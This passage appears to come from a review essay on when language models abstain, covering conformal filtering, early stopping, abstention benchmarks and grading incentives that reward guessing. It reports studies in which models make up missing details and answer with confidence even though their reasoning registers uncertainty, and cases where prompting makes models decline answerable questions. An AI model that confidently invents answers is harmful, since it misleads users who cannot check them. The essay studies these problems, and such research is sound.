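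By the same argument about sorted scores, the remaining claims are all true with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is a strong requirement, since a text with nine true claims and one false claim counts as wrong. One false claim with a high score also raises the threshold for all the others. Suppose a response has five claims with scores 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim scoring 4 is false. A threshold that removes it also removes the true claims scoring 3 and 1.

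Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves, after finding many errors in earlier labels from crowdworkers. The figures below are approximate.

| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | 25% |
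| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | 10% |

For biographies, filtering out claims is much better than abstaining on three quarters of the prompts. Most of the filtered responses lost about half their claims, and few became empty. But with so few calibration examples, the share of fully correct responses varied across random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The guarantee holds on average over such splits.

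The text left after filtering may be reliable without answering the question. In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to calculate $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$. It got the middle term wrong, so its total was wrong too. The filtered response kept the correct values of $i^5$ and $i^{45}$ but left out the total. An empty response also counts as correct, because it contains no false claims.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) criticizes this approach on similar grounds, arguing that cutting claims out of a finished text can make it incoherent and can't lead the model to write something more useful. It proposes changing how the model samples its response. One of its proofs covers a system that accepts a response only if the estimated probabilities of its successive parts multiply to at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the system would accept a response whose three parts have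 probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, since the product is 0.91. Adding a fourth part at 0.95 would lower the product to 0.87, so the system would reject the longer response.

The proof shows that accepted responses are correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This bound is more useful to a reader than one that counts empty responses as correct. But the proof assumes that each estimate equals the true probability that the part is correct given the earlier parts, which is the same strong assumption that Chow's rule makes.

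### Conformal abstention

If a response contains only one claim, deleting it amounts to abstaining. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses conformal methods to decide whether to answer or abstain. The system samples several responses to a question from a model and uses the same model to score how similar they are. It answers if the agreement is at least $\lambda$ and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

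The threshold again comes from calibration questions. Let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of these questions that the system would answer wrongly at threshold $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ only removes answers, so $W$ never goes up. The system uses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 questions and a 10% target, it may answer at most nine incorrectly. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for an error on the new question.

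On a dataset with long responses, scoring by agreement led to far fewer abstentions than scoring by text probability, with the same bound on errors. On TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long, the two scores did about equally well. That fits the reason for grouping answers by meaning, since the probability of a short answer is split among fewer alternative wordings.

The bound counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, it meets the 10% target, but a quarter of the answers that users see are wrong. Guaranteeing a selective risk of 10% requires a different bound. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues aim to bound the false discovery rate, which in this setting is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv bounded the same quantity for image classifiers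 in 2017.

### Stopping in the middle of a reasoning chain

All these methods need at least one complete response. Generating one takes a lot of computation when a model writes a long chain of thought, especially as wrong chains tend to be longer than right ones. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the system abstain after any token.

They treat writing as a sequence of actions, each of which adds a token, and include one extra action that ends the attempt. A right final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward $r$ between 0 and 1. After $t$ tokens, the value of continuing to the end is

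$$V_t = P(\text{final answer is right} \mid \text{question and first } t \text{ tokens}).$$

The system stops as soon as $V_t$ falls below $r$. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $1-r$, applied after every token.

Davidov and colleagues prove that if the system knows $V_t$ exactly, this rule earns at least as much on average as always answering or deciding from the question alone. It can still earn less than waiting. Suppose $r$ is 0.4 and $V_t$ has fallen to 0.35, so the system stops and earns 0.4. If the next few steps would have revealed whether the attempt would succeed, the system could have continued and stopped only on failure, for an average of 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.61. Because the rewards don't penalize token use, a system with exact probabilities loses no reward by waiting until just before the end, and the practical reason to stop early is to save computation.

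In practice $V_t$ has to be estimated. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network, with about 10,000 parameters, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the final answer would be right. Each position in a finished chain was a training example, labelled with the outcome of the whole chain. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, when the system abstained on 90% of them. The comparison methods decided either from the question alone or after 100 tokens.

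| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Best comparison method | Stopping at any token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3, 4 billion parameters | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both models started at almost 90% accuracy. Abstaining on 10% of the problems raised this to 92%, and abstaining on 90% raised it to 99%.

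These are large improvements over deciding from the question alone, although a perfect ranking would have reached 100% accuracy at 90% abstention. The partial chain evidently contains a lot of information about success that the question doesn't. When the system abstained on 10% of problems, it saved 63–86% as many tokens as a system deciding from the question alone, and at 90% abstention it saved 92–95% as many. The experiments did not include a score computed on the finished response, so they don't show whether stopping early selects answers as well as checking them at the end.

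After training on school maths problems, the small network did nearly as well on competition problems as a network trained on those, and the reverse transfer was only slightly worse. P(IK) had transferred less well from trivia to other tasks, but those tasks differed more from trivia than school maths does from competition maths.

Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to produce a chosen abstention rate. On new problems, the actual rate differed from the chosen one by about 1.2 percentage points on average. Unlike the conformal methods, this method does not bound the number of errors.

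### What a guarantee can hide

Conformal guarantees have the same two limits as Geifman and El-Yaniv's. They are averages over questions, and they need new questions to be comparable with the calibration questions. A system can meet a 10% error target overall while getting most biographies wrong, and it can miss the target once users ask for more biographies. Calibrating each kind of question separately would help with both problems, but it requires labelled examples of each kind and knowing in advance which kinds matter.

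The standard guarantees still hold when the confidence score is poor, but the system abstains more often. For example, if a model is right on 60% of questions and the limit is 10 wrong answers per 100 questions asked, a random score lets the system answer about 25 of them, 15 correctly. A score that ranks answers perfectly lets it answer 70, 60 correctly. With a poor score, Mohri and Hashimoto's method deletes more true claims, sometimes until nothing is left, and Quach and colleagues' method draws more samples and returns larger sets.

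Conformal methods therefore control errors but don't improve discrimination, which depends on the score. Higher accuracy also reduces abstention. If the model in the last example were right on 80% of questions, the system could answer 50 of them instead of 25 with the same random score and the same 10 errors. A larger model may therefore abstain less often in a conformal system without being any better at identifying its wrong answers.

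## Evidence that size and reasoning do not bring abstention, 2024 to 2026

The early evidence that larger models can identify questions they are likely to get wrong came from confidence scores. From 2024, several groups tested whether models decline to answer on their own. Most found that abstention stayed flat or fell as models became larger or were trained to reason.

### Fewer evasive replies, more wrong answers

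Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the BigScience project's open BLOOM series. Some models were only pretrained, while others were also post-trained to follow instructions. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within some distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by rearranging a schedule. The researchers worded each question 15 ways and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

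With size and post-training, models gave more correct replies but far fewer avoidant ones. From the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, released in 2022, wrong answers increasingly replaced avoidance. Avoidance recovered slightly in GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared in GPT-4.

To separate the effects of scale and post-training, Zhou and colleagues plotted the results against training compute for the models whose compute they knew. They also compared nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models that shared pretraining and differed only in post-training. Post-trained models avoided far fewer questions than models that were only pretrained, and gave many more wrong answers. Among the models that were only pretrained, wrong answers also became considerably more common as compute increased.

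They also divided the number of wrong answers by the number of wrong and avoidant replies, the same measure as AA-Omniscience's "hallucination rate", and found a large increase. This rate can rise even as the answers a user sees become more reliable. Suppose a small model gets 10 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and avoids 60, while a large one gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and avoids 5. The hallucination rate rises from 33% to 90%, but the selective risk falls from 75% to 47%. The large model still gives 15 more wrong answers, which is bad for anyone who can't check them. In a separate experiment, people often accepted the models' wrong answers as correct.

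Zhou and colleagues found only weak correlations between avoidance and question difficulty, and only for some models and tasks. Avoidance would have been more useful if models had avoided the hardest questions. They also found no level of difficulty at which a user could be confident that a model would either answer correctly or not answer.

Avoidance fell partly because models gave fewer replies that weren't answers at all, such as a pretrained model continuing the text with something irrelevant, which the "avoidant" category includes. Post-trained models improved by more often explaining that they did not know, but they did so inconsistently and too rarely to make up for the overall drop. The results are strong evidence that wrong answers replaced non-answers, but weaker evidence that models lost an ability to recognise their limits. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples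 of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B, but these anecdotes don't give a failure rate.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, also from 2024, similarly grades responses to short factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each question has a single agreed answer, so when a model declines to answer, it does so because of the limits of its own knowledge. The largest abstention benchmark of 2025 mostly tests whether models abstain when the question itself has a problem.

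### AbstentionBench and model size

AbstentionBench has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 of the datasets from a shortlist of 82. They made the other three from maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question, which might leave only "How many apples does she have left?" They also kept the complete questions to check whether models could answer them.

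They tested 20 models, including the pretrained and partly trained versions of some. The table lists average accuracy on answerable questions and average abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 74% | 68% |
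| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 67% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Size had almost no effect on abstention among the Llama 3.1 models on this benchmark. A 50-fold increase in parameters raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by only two percentage points. But it raised accuracy by only four points, so these three models are poor evidence that abstention lags accuracy as models grow.

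Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and recall is about 0.45. It falls to about 0.19 without the two models that had only pretraining, which did badly on both. Recall also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. It was nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

Better accuracy sometimes went with worse abstention. The FreshQA dataset includes questions about current affairs whose answers changed after the models were trained. Models that did better on its answerable questions abstained less on these outdated ones. This is plausible, since a model that can recall more facts is more likely to recall the old answer and has no direct way to detect that the answer has changed.

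### What reasoning training changed

DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model, and s1.1 is Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training. Comparing each with its original model holds size and pretraining constant. Abstention recall was 20 percentage points lower in DeepSeek R1 Distill and 28 points lower in s1.1, which are relative falls of 30% and 39%. The study's best-known figure, a 24% fall, is the average of the two percentage-point falls.

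Abstention also fell on maths and science questions, the subjects where reasoning models do best. The models often made up the missing information and then gave a definite answer. Their chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which fits the finding in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models register internally that a question is unsolvable but often fail to abstain.

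Part of the fall may come from the test procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues let each reasoning model write up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then forced it to start its reply. For s1.1, they did this by inserting the words "Final Answer:", which may encourage a definite answer. They didn't report how much recall changes without these words.

They also cut off s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. A higher limit raised accuracy, but recall did not improve on school maths problems with missing context and got worse on another set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on the science questions and the harder maths. On easier maths it often stopped on its own before 512 tokens, so raising the limit made little difference.

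o1's recall did not consistently rise or fall with the reasoning effort users selected. On science questions, it was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two maths datasets, it varied by no more than three points. o1's average recall over the whole benchmark was similar to that of the models without reasoning training. Reasoning models therefore do not necessarily abstain much less than other models, though OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to explain why o1 did not.

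Tülu 3 is a series of models built from pretrained versions of Llama 3.1. Its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see at which stage abstention changed.

| After this stage | 8B accuracy | 8B recall | 70B accuracy | 70B recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
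| Optimisation on preferences | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

In Tülu 3, preference optimisation raised recall by 10 points at both sizes. Reinforcement learning then lowered it by one or two points, far less than it fell in the two reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers discourage abstention, but the effect was small in Tülu 3.

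The Tülu 3 results also weaken the claim that size doesn't matter. After the same stages of training, the 70B model had 15 points more recall than the 8B model, but only four points more accuracy. The training data included examples from the same collection as one of the benchmark's datasets, and the larger model may have learned more from them. Still, size made a large difference with the Tülu 3 recipe and almost none with Meta's.

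Only some kinds of abstention improved in Tülu 3. The 8B model's abstention recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply after fine-tuning on example responses, probably because the examples included few such questions.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested reinforcement learning more directly. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

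"The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning" tested four models on unanswerable questions before and after this kind of training. Refusals fell in all four models on all three test sets, in some cases by more than 80%. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other refusal rates after training were 1% or lower. The "hallucination tax" in the title is this loss of refusals.

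The models lost most of an ability to abstain that was already small, with starting rates averaging between 0% and 20% over the three sets. The scoring was also much stricter than in AbstentionBench, because only the exact phrase "I don't know", in the place reserved for the final answer, counted as a refusal. A reply that pointed out the missing information without using the phrase would have counted as a failure.

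Song and colleagues also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to them. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then refused 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 0% to 8% after the standard training. The model with 1.5 billion parameters refused only 4%. It did learn to refuse when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, so it may have needed more examples. It was also the only model specialised in maths, so the difference is hard to attribute to size.

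The loss in accuracy was mostly small. The post-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. A larger share of unanswerable problems led to more refusals but lower accuracy in most of the models.

The training also seemed to carry over to other subjects. On a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, the three larger models refused 70% to 99%, compared with 1% to 9% before the training. Song and colleagues infer that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were about maths, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on this set. The result shows that the models refused more factual questions after the training, but not whether they could tell which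 ones were unanswerable.

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the training problems. Two authors checked 300 of these and found about 13% faulty, for example because the problem could still be solved. People had verified all 246 synthetic problems in the test set.

### How much the benchmark can tell us

Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, at 89%. The human labels covered 300 replies, half of which were used to measure the judge's final performance. All 300 replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge's accuracy on replies from reasoning models is unknown.

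The judge's errors probably don't explain the main results. Its accuracy, precision and recall on the labelled replies imply that it recognised 83% of abstentions and mistook about 9% of definite answers for abstentions. If it made these errors at the same rate for every model, it would shrink the differences between models by about a quarter, so the measured fall of 24 points in the reasoning models would correspond to a true fall of about 32. The judge could have produced the fall by mistake only if it was worse at recognising abstentions by reasoning models.

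More worryingly, the judge's prompt included the correct label for whether a model should abstain on each question. Although the prompt included a warning that this label could be noisy, the label could still bias the judge towards finding an abstention where one was called for, which would make every model look better than it is.

AbstentionBench's emphasis on recall is easier to defend because precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. However, the benchmark counts abstention on any answerable question as an error, even if the model would have answered wrongly, so an honest "I don't know" to a hard factual question lowers precision. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether models recognise gaps in their own knowledge.

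Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention improved recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without significantly reducing precision. They doubt that this fixes the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but I read the result more favourably. A prompt can't give a model much new ability, so the models could probably already recognise many of these situations and needed a better policy for when to abstain.

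 The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Medical questions

Two medical benchmarks from 2026 give models an explicit option to abstain. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, extended their preliminary work on medical exams to about 2,000 questions from two sources. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important fact from each question, and compared how often models abstained with and without that fact. They concluded that neither larger models nor more elaborate prompts helped much.

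The table shows the results for five sizes of Qwen 2.5 on questions from AMBOSS, a medical education company, when the models answered directly and saw no worked examples.

| Parameters | Accuracy without an abstention option | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| 1.5 billion | 27% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 19% | 26% |
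| 7 billion | 45% | 37% | 45% |
| 14 billion | 54% | 14% | 21% |

Accuracy rose with each step in model size, while abstention increased with size up to 7 billion parameters and then dropped by more than half. Removing the key fact raised each model's abstention by only one to nine points. Three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters almost never abstained, even when the fact was missing.

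Some of this reluctance may come from the prompt, which told models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to try their best to find it. Removing a fact also didn't always make a question unanswerable. When annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions, they thought abstaining was appropriate for 38. Qwen models had abstained on only five of those 38, a recall of 13%, but this is a very small sample.

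Other results are less usable. The AMBOSS tables give an abstention rate of exactly zero for every GPT model in every setting, which may be a scoring error. The comparison of Qwen models with and without a "thinking" mode also looks wrong, which makes it poor evidence about reasoning. In the AMBOSS results, the accuracy listed for thinking mode matches the average of two results without it, one with worked examples and one without.

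Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, encouraged abstention more strongly by removing the correct answer from the options and describing abstention as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. A misleading prompt therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low abstention rates on medical exams.

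### Questions for a robot

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested models that answer questions about indoor video, as a household robot might. The benchmark pairs 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that can't be answered as asked, such as whether the bathroom floor is wet when the robot has not been in the bathroom, or what is on the white cabinet when there are several.

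People recognised 91% of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43%, while GPT-5 recognised 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1%. An open Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters recognised 27%, more than GPT-5 or Claude. General capability was therefore a poor predictor of abstention across model families. The kind of question also mattered. Gemini recognised 86% of the questions that asked for unavailable information but only 4% of those with an unclear reference.

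Wu and colleagues report that abstention improved with size within the Qwen families. For Qwen3-VL this is only partly true, since recall peaked at 8 billion parameters. But recall alone misses an improvement in discrimination. Because the test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the published precision and recall also give the share of answerable questions that each model declined. If $H$ is the share of unanswerable questions it declined and $F$ the share of answerable ones, an approximate AUROC for telling the two apart is

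$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that the model's internal evidence has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread for both kinds of question. The table applies it to the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL.

| Parameters | Standard: $H$ | Standard: $F$ | Standard: AUROC | Reasoning: $H$ | Reasoning: $F$ | Reasoning: AUROC |
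| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 24% | 12% | 0.63 | 26% | 9% | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 28% | 7% | 0.74 | 27% | 6% | 0.75 |
| 8 billion | 34% | 7% | 0.77 | 27% | 5% | 0.76 |
| 32 billion | 31% | 4% | 0.80 | 22% | 2% | 0.82 |

On this estimate, larger models were better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with or without reasoning. At 8 and 32 billion parameters, reasoning made the models decline fewer questions of both kinds but hardly changed how well they told them apart. In this family, recall seems to have stopped rising because the models became more reluctant to abstain as they got better at telling the two kinds apart.

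A prompt that encouraged abstention did not make a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model better at choosing when to abstain. The model declined 76% of unanswerable questions, up from 29%, but also 58% of answerable ones, up from 9%. The share of questions on which it chose correctly between answering and declining stayed at about 60%.

Fine-tuning the same model on examples raised that share to 87%, but the model did just as well when Wu and colleagues trained it without the video, and a small text classifier that never saw the video reached 85%. The unanswerable questions evidently contained telltale words, such as "who". Larger models may also be better at detecting such words, so some of the improvement in the estimated AUROC could come from the wording of the questions rather than better understanding of the video.

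## The 2025 explanation: tests and rewards that favour guessing

The best-known explanation for why language models guess comes mainly from OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 paper with the birthday example, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing instead of saying "I don't know". A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with added experiments.

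### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model will make errors even when all its training text is true. They show this by comparing the task of generating a valid response with the task of judging whether a given response is valid. In the judging task, half the responses are valid and come from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random.

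Any language model can act as the judge. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible errors, the judge accepts a response when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ the share of responses that the judge gets wrong. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

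where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid responses. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses and their true share. This is the weak form of calibration described earlier, which pretraining tends to produce, so $\delta$ should be small.

The proof treats the errors the judge accepts separately from the valid responses it rejects. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the judging task, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice that share. If the valid responses the judge rejects have a true share of $q$, they add $q/2$ to its error rate. A calibrated model also gives rejected responses a total probability of about $q$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that can go to valid responses, because each rejected response has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$,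 and the rest goes to errors.

If a birthday never appears in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. The cut-off is 1/364 because there are 364 wrong dates. Since 1/365 is below it, the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half its task. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

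To estimate how often a model will face facts like this, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. If we remove one mention of a birthday from the training text at random, the remaining text lacks that birthday only if it was mentioned once. The share of mentions that are one-offs therefore estimates the chance that the next birthday to come up will be new. Call this share $s$. For $N$ training examples and arbitrary facts with 364 wrong answers each, they prove that with 99% probability

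$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size is about 12 percentage points at a million examples, but only half a point at a billion. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

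More training text repeats some facts that previously appeared only once, but it also adds new facts that appear only once. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same theory, concludes that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in models that go beyond their training examples.

The bound applies only to models that imitate the distribution of their training text. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a good post-trained model to be miscalibrated in this sense. (Such a model could still state accurate confidence in its answers, since $\delta$ concerns how often it writes each response.)

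### Why grading favours guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on facts it doesn't know, but most tests don't reward abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero.

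Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks, from four leaderboards, score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which contain expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users out of 10. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

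Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and all came from leaderboards of general ability. HELM, the collection behind one of these leaderboards, includes hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But developers tend to publish results on the famous tests, and Kalai and colleagues think a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh those.

They give an example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini but had lower accuracy.

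When one sentence in the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Assuming the instruction left its other answers unchanged, GPT-5-mini was right on only 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so its abstentions had been fairly well chosen.

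### The proposed penalty

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. This is Chow's rule with $t = 1-d$. Compared with a right answer, a blank loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1 + t/(1-t) = 1/(1-t)$, so a blank costs $1-t$ times as much as an error.

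The table shows how the penalty affects an answer with an 80% chance of being right. The last two columns apply the penalty to the SimpleQA results above, which came from prompts that didn't mention a scoring rule.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 80% confidence | GPT-5-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
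| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | −171.2 | −670.6 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2.) A model that is 80% confident raises its expected score by answering at every threshold in the table except 0.9. GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini under any of the penalties, but even GPT-5-mini would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

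Penalties for errors are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks and state them in each question. The right amount of guessing depends on the penalty, so no imperfect model can do best under every penalty unless it is told which one applies. A model that is told can in principle adjust how much it guesses. They call this behavioural calibration, and researchers can check it from a model's right and wrong answers without asking how confident it is.

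The *Nature* version tests a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method raised the score at every penalty for errors, including zero.

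The result with a penalty of zero comes partly from a change in the method, which had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so penalising errors was enough to make abstaining worthwhile. Stating the rule helped mainly by letting the system guess when errors carried no penalty.

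### How the incentive enters training

Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, when developers use them to choose data, training methods and which model to release. Reinforcement learning can apply the same incentive directly. Suppose a model abstains on a training problem with probability $a$, and its answers are right with probability $p$. If only right answers earn a reward, the average reward is $(1-a)p$. It falls by $p$ for each unit increase in $a$, so training lowers $a$ whenever the model can sometimes solve the problem. With the penalty included, the average reward is

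$$(1-a)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

and training lowers $a$ only when $p$ is above $t$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses this penalty as a training reward.

When $p$ is zero, a right-or-wrong reward has no direct effect on abstention, because every reply gets zero reward. If models also stop abstaining on these problems, they must be generalizing from problems they can sometimes solve. This effect might grow with model size. A larger model can sometimes solve more of the training problems, so the same reward would discourage abstention on more of them.

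Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model trained on their choices learns the same bias. Some developers have changed their training rewards. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several methods that reward abstention separately from right and wrong answers, but notes that these methods are still evaluated with binary scoring.

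### Incentives or size?

If incentives matter more than size, changing the reward should change how often a model abstains even if its size stays the same. The best evidence for this is Song and colleagues' experiment with maths problems. Training with right-or-wrong rewards nearly eliminated refusals, while training that rewarded "I don't know" made them common in the larger models. The second kind of training also changed the problems, but not the models' size or pretraining.

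The other half of the prediction, that size should matter little when the incentives are the same, has mixed support. Size made almost no difference to abstention in Llama 3.1 but a large difference in Tülu 3. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers rose with training compute even in models that had only been pretrained, which no grader had rewarded for guessing.

In announcing the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues go further and suggest that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. Their example is a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can decline, while one that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. This is plausible for a language that a model hasn't learned at all, but they don't test it.

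Tülu 3's results also don't fit the expected effects of training very well. Preference optimisation increased abstention, and right-or-wrong rewards then reduced it only slightly. The incentive to guess may have the predicted effect, but a smaller one than other parts of a training recipe.

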